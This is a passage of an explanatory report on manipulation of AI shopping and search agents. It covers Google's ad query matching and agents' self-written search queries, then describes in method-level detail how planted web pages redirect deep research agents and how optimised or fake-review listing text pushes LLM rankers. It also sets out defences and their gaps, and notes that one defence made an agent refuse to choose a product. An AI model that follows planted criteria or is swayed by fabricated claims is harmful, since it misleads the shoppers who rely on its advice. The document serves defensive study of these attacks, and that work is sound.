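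WIRED removed the piece, saying it didn't meet its editorial standards. Gray objected that WIRED hadn't spoken to her first, and that Google had supplied one page when she had asked for all the pages shown in court. She conceded that she might have misunderstood the slide and said she would have taken out the children's clothing example. But she maintained that Google's search and advertising teams were working together to turn non-commercial queries into commercial ones, which Google also denied.

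This evidence refutes the children's clothing claim. Gray's broader charge is harder to judge, because the material she posted doesn't establish it and a single slide about ads can't rule it out. The trial's secrecy made checking difficult. CJR, a magazine about journalism, describes sealed testimony and a request that the Justice Department take exhibits off the public internet. The secrecy also helps explain how a lawyer watching from the gallery came to base a serious accusation on a few seconds of reading.

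### Eligible ads and unpaid results

When someone searches for "children's clothing", as in Gray's example, Google can let a company that bid on "NIKOLAI-brand kidswear" enter the auction for the ad space. The company's ad may then appear at the top of the page, but the unpaid results underneath are still for "children's clothing". If Google had replaced the query, as Gray alleged, the unpaid results would have changed too, and a shop that sold no NIKOLAI clothes could have disappeared from them.

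Broader ad matching still has effects, many of them on advertisers. Suppose two companies bid $1.00 and $0.60 for a click in a second-price auction, so the winner pays $0.60. If looser matching brings in a third company that bids $0.90, the winner's price rises to $0.90 even though its own bid hasn't changed. The third company may not have wanted to compete for that search. Google's auctions also consider ad quality, but extra bidders can push up prices in much the same way.

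Shoppers may see more ads, and less relevant ones. Some marketers who replied to Sullivan argued that ads do affect unpaid results in practice, because more ads push the unpaid links further down the page, where fewer people click them. That is a fair point about page layout, but it isn't evidence that Google changed the query behind those links.

### What the court found about keyword matching

In its main decision, in August 2024, the court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. A Justice Department courtroom slide, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, reproduces the passage on keywords. The court found that Google's text ads had become worse because advertisers received less information about the searches that triggered their ads and "no longer can opt out of keyword matching". It also found that Google had profitably raised ad prices well above the competitive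 level.

In proposed findings reposted as *Google Has Monopoly Power In The U.S. Text Ads Market*, the plaintiffs had argued that broader matching pulled unwilling advertisers into auctions and so raised the price per click for everyone else in them. They cite an exhibit that associates this "increased auction pressure" with a "dramatic" increase in prices. Another exhibit contains a prediction that advertisers would react with hostility to a further change because they "do not see the benefit". These are one side's arguments and choice of documents, so they carry less weight than the court's findings.

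The court found that advertisers had lost control over which searches their ads could match. This supports part of the complaint about Google, but not the part that made headlines. It doesn't show that Google replaced users' searches or sold changes to its unpaid results.

The plaintiffs also asked the court to restore that control by making Google bring back an "exact match" option, which would let advertisers bid only on the searches they name, and give advertisers more detailed data on individual queries. The judge refused both requests in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued that September, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that either measure would promote competition in search text ads. The ruling addressed the remedy and left the earlier finding about lost control in place.

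Google must disclose material changes to its ad auctions so that it can't raise prices by secretly adjusting them. Advertisers may learn about a change without learning which searches their ads now match.

AI search could make this harder to trace. A system that shows ads with AI answers, as Google's does, could match an ad to the user's question, to the background queries the model writes, or to the finished answer. If it used the background queries, a vacuum maker might pay for a click on an ad matched to a search that no person typed. The 2025 ruling doesn't entitle the company to the query-level data that would reveal this.

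## AI search tools that write their own queries

Unlike the stores described above, which send rewritten queries to their own catalogues, an AI search tool searches the open web and can read the first results before it writes the next query. A query may contain the user's words, a brand name from the model's memory, or a term from a page that anyone could have published. Researchers have observed all three in commercial tools, but they have seen outsiders deliberately exploit terms from web pages only in controlled tests.

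### Several short searches for one long request

The best record of these searches comes from users' chat histories. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is based on 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, 84% of them with ChatGPT. The 613 recruited users requested their data under European privacy law and donated it to the researchers. Shopping was among the topics that most often led to a web search.

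| Assistant | Searches per request | Pages returned per request | Share of returned pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.07 | 43 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.80 | 17 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.55 | 41 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.63 | 14 | 34.1% |

*Averages for requests that led to a web search.*

Amani and colleagues' count of DeepSeek searches is doubtful, because they also say that DeepSeek's data exports don't reveal the queries. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several searches at once, while Claude sent one at a time, so each of its searches could use the results of the previous one.

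These search patterns depend on the product as well as the model. When the researchers sent 1,000 of the users' opening messages to the companies' APIs, only OpenAI's model still sent searches in parallel. It ran searches in response to 140 of the messages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 825.

The tools also shorten what people write. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 words, but almost all the tools' searches had fewer than 10 to 15. These searches were still longer than the two to four words people typically type into a search engine.

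Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues found something similar in open-source search agents (*A Picture of Agentic Search*, 2026). Questions that combined several facts averaged 15.7 words, and two of the agents cut them to searches of about 8.5 and 9.4 words. Questions of about six words stayed almost the same length. This suggests the agents were splitting long questions into steps, which is a sensible way to answer them.

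Splitting a request into several searches is riskier when the user is shopping. A tool might search for quiet vacuum cleaners, then for light ones, then for ones under $200. Each search covers only one requirement, so a page that matches it may recommend a vacuum that fails the other two. The shopper then depends on the model to apply all three requirements when it ranks the products.

### Where the added words come from

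Amani and colleagues also traced the words in each search. In the first round, about 80% of the words matched the conversation history and 30% matched the latest message. The shares total more than 100%, so a word can evidently count towards both.

The conversation therefore strongly influences what a tool searches for. This usually helps the user, who doesn't have to repeat a budget or a shoe size. But it also lets the earlier kinds of manipulation affect the search. If a shopper taps a sponsored question about one vacuum cleaner, that brand stays in the conversation, and the tool may include it in a later query.

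In later rounds, the queries increasingly contained words from earlier search results. Search results supplied a substantial share of the new words on Grok but only a small share on ChatGPT and Claude, where most still came from the conversation. The researchers left DeepSeek out of this comparison. They couldn't always tell whether a word came from a page or from the model's memory, since a common product name could come from either.

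Outsiders can influence a tool's queries through search results, which neither the user nor the platform writes. Suppose a shopper asks for a quiet vacuum, and one of the first pages the tool reads says that buyers should check the "hush rating", a term one manufacturer made up for a test that only it runs. The tool might search for that term next. Independent reviewers have never used it, so the manufacturer's own pages would have almost no competition in the results.

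The same behaviour is useful when the page is trustworthy, as in OpenAI's example of the biotech researcher. A tool that ignored everything it read would be safer from planted terms but worse at research.

Users would struggle to identify a page that supplied a search term, because the page may not appear among the answer's sources. ChatGPT cited only 13.3% of the pages its searches returned, and Grok cited 1.8%.

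### Brand names in the first search

A model can also add a brand before it has read anything. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put 80 questions that named no brand to commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. They based the questions on real Italian searches about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance, and travel. They asked each question with and without web search, and with and without a description of the buyer, collecting 19,200 answers.

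OpenAI's API lists a model's searches in order, so the researchers could check which brands appeared in the first one. They sorted brands into five groups by how often Italians search for them on Google. Among the travel brands that GPT's answers mentioned, 7% of those in the least popular group appeared in the first search, compared with 45% of those in the most popular group. For insurance, the figures were 1% and 8%.

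GPT hadn't opened a web page yet, so those names couldn't have come from one during the conversation. They probably came from the training text, where popular brands appear more often. This bias is accidental, since nobody had to pay for it or plan it. It may not even be a mistake, because a travel company may be well known for good reason. But a small company with a better offer is less likely to reach the shortlist when the tool searches for its larger rival by name.

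Web search made almost no difference to this, even though it can find brands that the model has little information about. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it.

The queries seem to affect which brands a tool recommends. On all three companies' models, answers to the same question mentioned more similar brands when their searches were more similar. This was still true after Monaco and colleagues removed brand names from the searches before comparing them, so the link isn't only due to models searching for a brand and then recommending it.

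Adding a description of the buyer also changed the searches. In three of the four sectors, a price-related word appeared in 25% to 46% of cases without a description, but in 86% to 96% with two of the descriptions, both of which included a wish to spend as little as possible. The description also slightly weakened the advantage of popular brands in most of the comparisons where it made a significant difference. Shoppers who state what they need may therefore get better-matched results and also give smaller sellers a fairer chance.

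### When a search names the brand

*From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) gives examples of self-written queries that add a requirement without naming anyone. For a user "looking for a new mascara", the tool ran one search for the best mascaras and another for how to choose one, including its ingredients. When another user asked about document management for law firms, ChatGPT searched for free, open-source systems. The published prompts are excerpts, so the second user may have asked for open source in the missing part. If not, the search favoured free software over paid products.

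Tannenbaum then measured how often an answer mentions a brand when the tool's searches lead to the brand's website or include its name. The data cover 34,960 answers that GPT and Gemini gave between June and September 2026 to questions that didn't name the brand Tannenbaum was tracking.

| What the visible search path contained | GPT answers naming the brand | Gemini answers naming the brand |
|---|---|---|
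| Neither the brand's site nor its name | 2.8% of 15,524 | 3.8% of 13,801 |
| A citation of the brand's site | 49.0% of 1,769 | 58.4% of 3,415 |
| The brand's name in a search | 64.4% of 59 | 84.8% of 33 |
| Both | 91.4% of 128 | 100% of 231 |

The results in the bottom rows are striking but describe rare events. GPT included the brand's name in a search in 187 of 17,480 cases (1.1%), and Gemini did so in 264 (1.5%). Only about one in ten of the answers that mentioned the brand followed such a search. Neither the brand's site nor its name appeared in the visible path for 30% of GPT's mentions and 19% of Gemini's. In those cases, the model may have drawn on its training data or found the brand on another site.

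Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of Aiso Boost, which sells software for measuring brands' visibility in AI search. The company benefits if brands believe that search exposure matters. The raw data are private, so outsiders can't fully check the analysis.

The data are also observational, so they don't show that a search naming the brand causes the recommendation. A model that would have recommended a brand anyway may search for it to check the price or find a link, in which case removing the brand from the search might not change the recommendation. Citations have the same problem, because a tool may cite a brand's website after it has already selected the brand.

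Tannenbaum partly addresses this by comparing repeated runs of the same question for the same brand, excluding runs in which a search included the brand's name. The brand appeared 40 percentage points more often on GPT when the answer cited its site, and 49 points more often on Gemini. The comparison rules out fixed differences between brands and between questions, but not something that changed from one run to the next and affected both the citation and the mention.

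A brand's record in the model's earlier answers was a better predictor of whether an answer would mention the brand than the current searches and citations were. Tannenbaum scored each prediction by how often it ranked an answer that mentioned the brand above one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On GPT, the brand's record in earlier answers scored 0.937, the current searches and citations together with the type of question scored 0.880, and everything combined scored 0.963. Searches and citations therefore add information, but much of their apparent effect could be a preference the model already had.

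Researchers could separate the two by intercepting an open-source agent's search, adding or removing a brand name, and letting the agent continue. If the recommendation changed with the edited search, the query would be responsible. Tannenbaum proposes changing one stage at a time in future work, but hasn't yet done so.

### How one page can redirect a whole investigation

Deep research agents depend most heavily on their own queries. These agents, which OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer, search the web for minutes or longer and then write a report with citations. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted documents could change what such an agent investigates.

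The agent first runs a broad search on the user's question and uses the results to plan a list of narrower tasks. It then retrieves pages for each task and summarises them. The summaries lead to follow-up questions, which start another round of planning and retrieval. After the last round, the agent combines the summaries into a report.

A misleading page normally competes with every other page on its subject in a single search. But when a tool adds new tasks based on the pages it reads, a misleading page can cause it to add that page's subject to its list. The tool then searches for more pages on the same subject, and the attacker may have written most of them.

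In one test case, the question was about the current state of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents promoted sonofusion, the idea of producing fusion with sound waves, as the leading method. The agent added sonofusion to its plan, and 77% of its tasks matched the attacker's story.

Influence can grow with each round, but it doesn't have to. Suppose a quarter of the agent's tasks concern the planted subject and every task leads to the same number of follow-ups. If each follow-up stays on its parent's subject, the share remains at a quarter forever. It grows if ordinary tasks pick up the planted subject too. If a fifth of their follow-ups do so, the share becomes:

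0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40

After another round, the share reaches 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.52. But if 60% of the follow-ups on the planted subject return to the original question, the share after one round is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25, the same as at the start.

### What Pan and colleagues measured

The test used gpt-researcher, an open-source agent, with OpenAI models that were already dated by mid-2026. It covered 25 questions in five categories. For each question, the researchers chose a false or misleading story and prepared up to five documents that supported it. They ran everything offline, and for every task they ranked the planted documents together with real search results. Only the highest-ranked pages reached the agent.

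To score a report, another AI model picked 30 claims from it and checked whether each matched something in the planted documents. The score is the share of claims that matched, with more weight on claims about causes and claims that frame the whole subject. Human reviewers agreed with the matching in 95% of the 300 cases they checked. The researchers chose the weights themselves, but other weightings gave the same overall pattern.

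With five planted documents, the average score was 26.4%. Comparisons of methods scored 14.2%, while forecasts scored 35.1%. Pan and colleagues suggest that comparisons are harder to redirect because the report has to set the options side by side. A shopping request resembles a comparison, so the average probably overstates the risk to shoppers from this attack.

To find out whether the task list or the retrieved documents caused the harm, they saved the task lists from runs with one planted document and from runs with five. They then reused each list with either one or five documents available for retrieval.

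| Planted documents available | Task list from a one-document run | Task list from a five-document run |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.1% | 22.8% |
| Five | 14.1% | 29.5% |

With the first task list, four extra documents had no effect, because the agent rarely searched for what they discussed. With the second, even one document produced a score of 22.8%. This is good evidence that the redirected plan caused much of the harm. Differences of a few points may be noise, though, because five documents on the same 25 questions gave 26.4% in the main experiment and 29.5% here.

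More rounds didn't make the reports worse overall, but they changed how the reports presented the planted story. With three planted documents, the score stayed between 13% and 16% at all four depths the researchers tried. Shallow reports tended to frame the story as a way of looking at the subject, which a reader could recognise as an opinion. Deeper reports repeated parts of it as fact, so a reader would have less reason to question those claims.

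The simulation made the attack easier than it would be in practice. When the researchers planted five documents, these made up 52% of the pages the agent retrieved. The simulation also left out site reputation and search engines' spam filters, and Pan and colleagues describe the scores as an upper bound. An attacker would find it hard to supply half the pages about nuclear fusion, but could more realistically do so for a little-known kitchen appliance.

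### The same idea applied to shopping

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested redirection on product recommendations. The study used five invented products in each of 20 categories, such as robot vacuums and electric cargo bikes. Because the products were invented, the models couldn't have remembered anything about them. One product in each category was clearly the best on the usual criteria, and the agent always chose it when there was no manipulation.

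The researchers then planted pages that promoted the third-best product using an invented buying criterion, like the "hush rating" above. The agent picked that product first in 16% of runs when it had plenty of honest pages about the category, and in 28% when it had few. When the planted pages simply called the product the best, the agent picked it first in 0% and 6% of runs. The agent could check such praise against other reviews, but no honest page discussed the invented criterion.

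The agent searched for the criterion by name in 72% of runs with plenty of honest pages and 88% of runs with few. It also found the planted material without redirected searches. When honest pages were scarce, the first round of ordinary searches turned up pages about the criterion in 82% of runs. Limiting the agent to one round cut the attack's success from 12.5% to 6.2% on two of the models, but in a test of this size, that difference could be due to chance.

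The three models differed widely. When honest pages were scarce, Qwen3.8-Flash picked the promoted product in 47.5% of runs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 7.5%. DeepSeek still mentioned the invented criterion in every report, but seems to have treated it as one more fact about the products that seldom decided the ranking. A model can therefore follow a misleading search and still give sound advice, as long as it weighs the results against what the shopper asked for.

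The collection of pages was tiny compared with the web, and the search engine only matched keywords. The results show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it would succeed against a commercial shopping assistant.

### Keeping the agent on the original question

Pan and colleagues compared four defences on ten of their questions, where the attack scored 38.5% without any defence. Filtering out unnatural-looking text reduced the score to 29.3%, rewording the query reduced it to 24.6%, and retrieving more pages reduced it to 23.9%. The simplest defence was the most effective, reducing the score to 18.3% by repeating the user's original question to the model whenever the model planned new tasks or wrote follow-ups. It also raised the reports' quality rating, probably because they stayed closer to the subject.

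The same defence lowered the average score on two other open-source agents, from 15.9% to 6.6% on one and from 7.5% to 4.0% on the other. Each test used only ten questions, and the scores varied so much between questions that the exact reductions are unreliable.

Luo and colleagues had less success with a related method, which measured how similar each new query was to the original question and discarded the least similar ones. The defence reduced the share of runs that searched for the invented criterion from 76% to 54%, but the promoted product still came first in 20% of runs, the same as without it.

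The two results are compatible because repeating the question and discarding dissimilar queries are different methods, and the attacks differed too. Sonofusion can lead an agent away from a general question about fusion, but a search about an invented vacuum cleaner rating is still about vacuum cleaners, so it looks like a reasonable next step. The filter removed only 39% of the queries that mentioned an invented criterion, along with 9% of the normal ones. The agent also often found the planted pages in the first round, before there were any follow-up queries to discard.

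Telling the agent to cross-check its sources worked better, reducing the promoted product's share of top picks from 20% to 8.8%. But the agent became too cautious. When nobody had planted anything, it chose the best product in 86% of runs, down from 100%, mostly because it sometimes refused to pick one. A shopper might accept that for an expensive purchase but would find it annoying for a small one.

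The researchers' own method labels pages that the agent found only because a single website had introduced a term. The model must not let claims supported only by those pages decide its conclusion. This reduced the attack's success rate to 15% without harming ordinary recommendations, but a modified attack largely got around it. The principle is still sound, because if an agent searches for a criterion by name, finding ten pages about it doesn't show that the criterion matters.

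### What has happened outside the laboratory

Commercial models have shown bias without any attacker. GPT put popular brands into its first search when it answered questions based on ordinary people's queries. In donated conversations, models, especially Grok, also reused words from search results in later queries. An attack would need this behaviour, but the donated data don't show anyone exploiting it.

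The evidence for deliberate redirection comes from controlled tests. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks on AI search and related safety problems, and found none that followed planted content through a commercial deep research product. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, because it included Gemini Deep Research in a controlled evaluation with documents written to support false conclusions. The agents tested could adopt those conclusions even when other AI models consistently recognised the documents as misleading. Defences applied before and after the agents did their research reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The study brings the evidence closer to products people use, but it doesn't document a seller redirecting a real customer's search.

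To catch a seller, an investigator would need records of both what the tool searched for and what it read. A brand name in the very first query can't have come from a search result, so it points to the model or the conversation. If an unusual term first appears in the third query, the investigator would need the pages from the first two rounds to find out who introduced it. Pezzuti and colleagues recorded the queries, retrieved documents and written reasoning of open-source agents in order, which makes such tracing possible. They left out commercial agents because those don't expose the intermediate steps. The donated chat histories fill part of this gap because they include queries and page addresses, but a seller can edit a page after the assistant has read it.

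## Rewriting product listings instead of queries

Researchers have studied manipulated listings far more than manipulated queries. Here, a seller edits its own product text until an LLM ranker places the product higher, without changing the shopper's query. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the general name for changing web or product text so that AI systems cite or recommend it more often, by anything from clearer descriptions to hidden instructions. Some of the published results are striking, and sellers could copy them. Platforms have some useful defences, but most of them inspect the listing, which stays the same when an attacker rewrites only the query.

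### From gibberish to readable text

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) wrote listings for ten fictional coffee machines and asked Llama-2 to recommend an affordable one. They added a row of asterisks to the listing for the $199 ColdBrew Master, which the model almost never recommended because of its price. A search program then repeatedly replaced tokens in that row to make the answer more likely to begin with "1. ColdBrew Master". After 100 rounds, Llama-2 listed the machine first, ahead of products costing $29 and $59, and described it as relatively inexpensive.

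The winning text was a jumble of word fragments and symbols that any shopper would notice. When the researchers shuffled the products, text tuned on one fixed order improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of answers. Tuning the text on shuffled lists made it more reliable.

Later work tried to make the added text readable. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) present Rank Anything First, which extends a product description one token at a time and scores each candidate token on two losses:

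ranking loss = average of −log p(each token of the product's name at the top of the answer)

readability loss = −log p(candidate token | description so far)

The ranking loss resembles the one Lin and colleagues used to pick synonyms for prompts, but here the attacker changes the listing. The method first shortlists 512 tokens with a quick estimate, then calculates both losses exactly for each one and combines them:

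combined loss = 40 × ranking loss + *w* × readability loss

The weight *w* is 2 × (1 − entropy/maximum entropy), where entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next word. After "stainless", the model assigns nearly all the probability to "steel", so *w* is high and an odd word is penalized heavily. Where many words would fit, *w* is lower and the method can more freely choose one that promotes the product.

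Suppose a promotional word has a ranking loss of 1.00 and a readability loss of 6, while a more natural word has losses of 1.10 and 2. If entropy is at 10% of its maximum, *w* is 1.8 and the natural word has the lower combined loss (47.6 versus 50.8). If entropy is at 70%, *w* is 0.6 and the promotional word has the lower combined loss (43.6 versus 45.2). The method adds some randomness to the final choice so that it doesn't keep choosing the same kind of phrase.

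Xing and colleagues tested 30-token additions on books, cameras and coffee machines, with ten products in each list. Across four older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the target product's mean rank ranged from 2.36 to 5.33, where chance would give 5.5. Both extremes came from the same DeepSeek model, with 2.36 for coffee machines and 5.33 for books.

The readability loss improved the ranking as well as helping to disguise the manipulation. On Llama 3.1, the mean rank (lower is better) was 3.69 with both losses, 5.01 with the ranking loss alone and 5.81 with the readability loss alone. But the method often used the same phrases, such as "stainless steel body", on different products. A platform could catch those by searching its catalogue for repeated wording.

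The attack failed on a stronger model. Camera listings tuned on Llama 3.1 had a mean rank of 3.37 on that model and 5.76 on GPT-5.1, slightly worse than chance. Xing and colleagues call the attack partially effective on GPT-5.1 because an older method did worse, at 5.95, but neither figure is evidence that the text promoted the products.

### How much depends on the test

The gains also shrink when the attacker doesn't know how the ranker's instructions are worded. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods on 729 target items, using the same ranking prompt and shuffled lists for every method. Xiyang Hu worked on both *GEO-Bench* and Rank Anything First, so the comparison was unlikely to be biased against the latter.

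Rank Anything First gained 0.026 on Llama 3.1, on a scale where 1 means moving from last place to first. In a list of ten, that is about a quarter of a place. The six best ordinary rewrites, which an LLM produced without seeing the ranker, gained 0.7 to 1.1 places. The strongest method gained 1.6 places by proposing additions, checking how the ranker responded and building on the best ones. A seller therefore gains more from testing changes on the real system than from having a similar model's weights.

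Nimase and colleagues also scored the same set of texts from an earlier attack with two test scripts. The average gain was 0.25 under the attack's own script and 0.05 under the shared one. Headline success rates from different studies therefore aren't comparable, including the much higher rates for newer models.

### Invented reviews and rankings on stronger models

*Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CORE, which always tries to promote the last of ten products returned by an Amazon search. An LLM writes an argument for ranking that product first, the researchers append it to the listing, and the LLM revises the argument after seeing the new ranking. The argument can read like step-by-step reasoning about what a buyer needs, or like a review by a customer who bought the item and compared it with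 its rivals.

With the better version of the added text for each model, the last product reached the top five in 91.4% of cases, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%. Without the added text, it had never reached the top five. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3. GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded more to reasoning, while Gemini and Grok responded more to reviews.

These figures are for a seller who knows the request and the competing listings and can test each draft on the model it wants to influence. The effect was still serious when researchers, including three of CORE's developers, reran the method on GPT-4o-mini with at most five rounds of revision. The product came first in 32.8% of cases with reasoning and 55.6% with reviews.

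*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) tested two production models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with real web pages. The researchers asked each model for the best restaurants, hotels, wildlife tours and vegan pizzas in particular cities, saved the pages it found, and edited a copy of one page to promote a business mentioned there. The model then answered from the same pages in the same order, so any change in that business's rank came from the edit. An attacking LLM had 20 attempts with each technique.

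The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, compared with none of the 160 answers based on the unedited pages. When the researchers reused the 62 successful edits in new sessions, the business came first 80.5% of the time overall, 93.6% with Haiku and 58.3% with Sonnet.

The 50% success rate slightly overstates how well the method works, because a quarter of the trials used only techniques that had worked well earlier. In the trials of all 23 techniques, the rate was 43.5%. Only 12 of the 124 trials succeeded on the first attempt. A real business would also have to wait for the search tool to fetch each new version of its page.

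Plain claims worked better than commands. Adding a made-up "Editors' Top 5" or a question-and-answer section to the visible page moved the business almost to the top on average, while instructions to rank it first raised it much less. In one trial, the attacking LLM started with vague praise for a tour operator and ended with an invented statistic that the operator was "ranked #1 of 123" with 1,057 reviews. Sonnet attributed the claim to the company's own marketing when the operator was second, but stated it as fact once the operator was first.

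Holding the pages fixed makes the cause clear, but it doesn't test whether an edited page would reach the model. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) tests whether planted text survives retrieval and reranking, the steps that decide which pages the model receives, and notes that earlier work bypassed the reranker. Caville and colleagues show what an edited page can do after it passes those steps, for four questions and one company's models.

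### When rankers penalise hype

The robustness tests in *E-GEO* look more reassuring. *E-GEO* required its five rankers to name products with suspicious descriptions and move them down the list. It then used GPT-4.1 to rewrite listings in 14 manipulative ways, including fake awards, invented reviews, false urgency and hidden instructions to rank the product first.

The more often a ranker flagged a style of rewriting, the more places the product tended to lose. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged most of the attacks, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama flagged fewer. Even listings rewritten in the style of an ordinary advertisement dropped by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the ranker.

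The researchers then had an LLM revise four of the rewriting prompts, including a harmless control, to make listings rank high without being flagged. On average, the flag rate fell by 60 percentage points and the products' rank improved by 2.2 places. One of the prompts had originally asked for extreme superlatives. Every ranker flagged all of its listings, and they lost 4.14 places on GPT-5. By the end, the prompt asked for careful prose that stuck to the facts. The rankers flagged fewer than 8% of the resulting listings, which gained 0.52 places on GPT-5.

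The researchers conclude that rank gains under these conditions come from better content, not manipulation. This is fair for the crude attacks but less certain for subtle ones, because the same model both ranked the products and flagged suspicious descriptions. A calm, specific lie that misled the model during ranking would probably also go unflagged.

Caville and colleagues' tour operator shows how this could happen. In both experiments, the optimiser switched from hype to specific, sober statements because those worked better on the models. Caville and colleagues allowed the attacker to lie, whereas *E-GEO*'s ordinary rewriting prompts kept an instruction to preserve the facts. Volunteers who checked 100 rewrites from one of those prompts rated their faithfulness to the original at 91 out of 100 on average.

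### Persuasion and good description

A listing that says "58 decibels on the highest setting" is good description if someone measured the noise, but manipulation if the seller made the number up. The wording is the same in both cases, so you can't tell them apart by style. You can't tell them apart by the seller's aim either, since honest sellers also want to rank first.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, proposes four tests and requires a rewrite to pass all of them. The facts and their qualifications must stay true. Statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable. The text must inform the reader and not give the model hidden commands. The seller must disclose its commercial interest and not invent faults in its competitors.

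For the quiet vacuum cleaner, moving a genuine noise measurement to the top of the listing passes easily. A fake test result fails, even if it is written in neutral prose. A true result also fails if the rewrite removes a qualification, such as that the noise was measured only on the lowest setting. Most of these tests need evidence from outside the listing, so a ranker asked to spot manipulative wording can catch only some of the manipulation.

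Wording that passes these checks can still affect the sale. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures that effect in money by raising the price of a product with a badge or endorsement until an AI shopper chooses it only half the time. If the shopper is evenly split between a $200 vacuum with a badge and a matching $180 one without it, the badge is worth $20. Across 113,472 trials on seven models, the study finds that cues that look equally strong at equal prices can be worth very different amounts. The premium may be justified for a genuine safety certificate, but for an empty "top choice" badge it is money the shopper could lose.

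### How SCI-Defense reads a listing

A platform can't verify every claim, but it can look for text that pushes too hard. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, have an LLM judge score each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices:

- appeals to authority, such as stacked endorsements
- social proof, such as "everyone is switching"
- scarcity or urgency
- attacks on competitors
- a story that leads the reader step by step to a verdict

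One device used forcefully is enough. When the highest of the five scores, *m*, is at least 0.65, the listing's total is at least:

0.5 + 0.6 × (*m* − 0.65)

The system flags any product with a total score of 0.55 or more. A product whose highest score is 0.7 gets a total of 0.53, which normally passes, while a highest score of 0.8 gives 0.59. In one test, a fake review moved an engine hose from tenth place to first by describing how competing hoses had failed. The judge gave its guided story 0.9, for a total of 0.65. Two simpler checks look for unnatural strings and for listings that try to match every possible search. The platform moves flagged products to the bottom and records the reason, so a seller can appeal.

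SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of CORE's reasoning texts and 96.2% of its reviews, while wrongly flagging 1.2% of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed a product into the top three. Paraphrasing every listing before ranking also stopped most attacks in a smaller test, but it pushed 4.0% of honest products out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

Even a 1.2% false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms in a large shop. In a catalogue of a million listings where 1% used CORE's methods, the system would catch about 9,300 of them and wrongly flag about 11,900 honest ones. The measured detection rate may also be too high, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote the attacks and judged them. A GPT-4o judge agreed with 98.9% of the decisions in a sample, but it comes from the same model family.

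The judge is designed to ignore whether claims are true. The system flagged only 2.7% of listings with added statistics and 1.9% of those stuffed with keywords. It flagged only one of 120 listings that named every conceivable user and setting, although this trick improved the product's rank for 17.5% of queries. These weaker attacks rarely reached the top three, so missing them does less harm than missing a CORE review. Caville and colleagues' invented rankings are more worrying, and Yu and colleagues didn't test the system on those.

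Nimase and colleagues found similar gaps with a simpler judge. When set to flag 6% of unaltered listings, the judge caught only 22% of the additions from one version of the strongest attack, and the attack kept about three quarters of its gain. A keyword filter caught different listings, but using both still left the attack with nearly half of its gain.

### Changing a listing and changing a query

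The two routes can produce the same wrong recommendation, but they differ in almost everything a defender would look at.

| | Changed listing | Changed query |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | The seller, or anyone who can edit a page about the product | A prompt provider, website, assistant, platform, AI model or retrieved page |
| Products affected | One directly; the others move to make room | Potentially every candidate, including some that drop out of the search |
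| Shoppers affected | Anyone whose search returns the listing | Anyone whose request passes through the rewrite |
| What the platform can see | The old and new product text | Both queries if it made the change; often only the new one if somebody else did |
| Evidence of manipulation | False, pushy or hidden text | A need that disappeared or appeared between the two queries |

Any seller can edit its own listing without help, but to change queries it usually has to pay or persuade somebody closer to the shopper, or become a prompt provider itself. This is probably part of the reason researchers have paid more attention to listings, which are also public and easy to experiment on.

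Editing a listing to lift a product from tenth place to first typically moves the other nine down by one without changing their order, while changing the query can reorder all ten. Replacing "quiet" with "powerful" in a query would help every powerful vacuum, so it's an imprecise method for a seller whose rivals share its strengths. A listing edit is more precise, but the edited listing has to compete with the others. *E-GEO* tested one seller at a time, so its results don't show how market shares would change if every seller rewrote their listings.

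No study has compared a changed listing with a changed prompt on the same products and models. Luo and colleagues came closest when they planted three web pages for each attack on research agents. In every run, the agents read the pages that praised the target product, and they nearly always cited them, but those pages raised the product's average rank by only 0.09 places. Pages that introduced an invented buying criterion raised it by 0.50 places. The criterion affected both what the agents searched for and how they judged what they found, so the larger gain can't be attributed to the new queries alone.

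A filter for commands aimed at AI had no effect on the invented criterion because the pages contained no commands. The product came first in 20% of runs with or without the filter. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a similar problem that checks at checkout can miss. A merchant's claim about availability or a product's lineage can lead a shopping agent to a more expensive item, but the cart still shows a displayed product at its displayed price.

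A changed query is even harder for a listing check to catch, because every listing can be honest, as with vacuums A and B earlier. SCI-Defense's judge reads only the product text and the names of competing products, so it gives the same scores whether the query says "quiet" or "powerful". The system's relevance check uses the query the platform received. If somebody replaced "quiet" before the request arrived, that check would treat B as a good match for the shopper.

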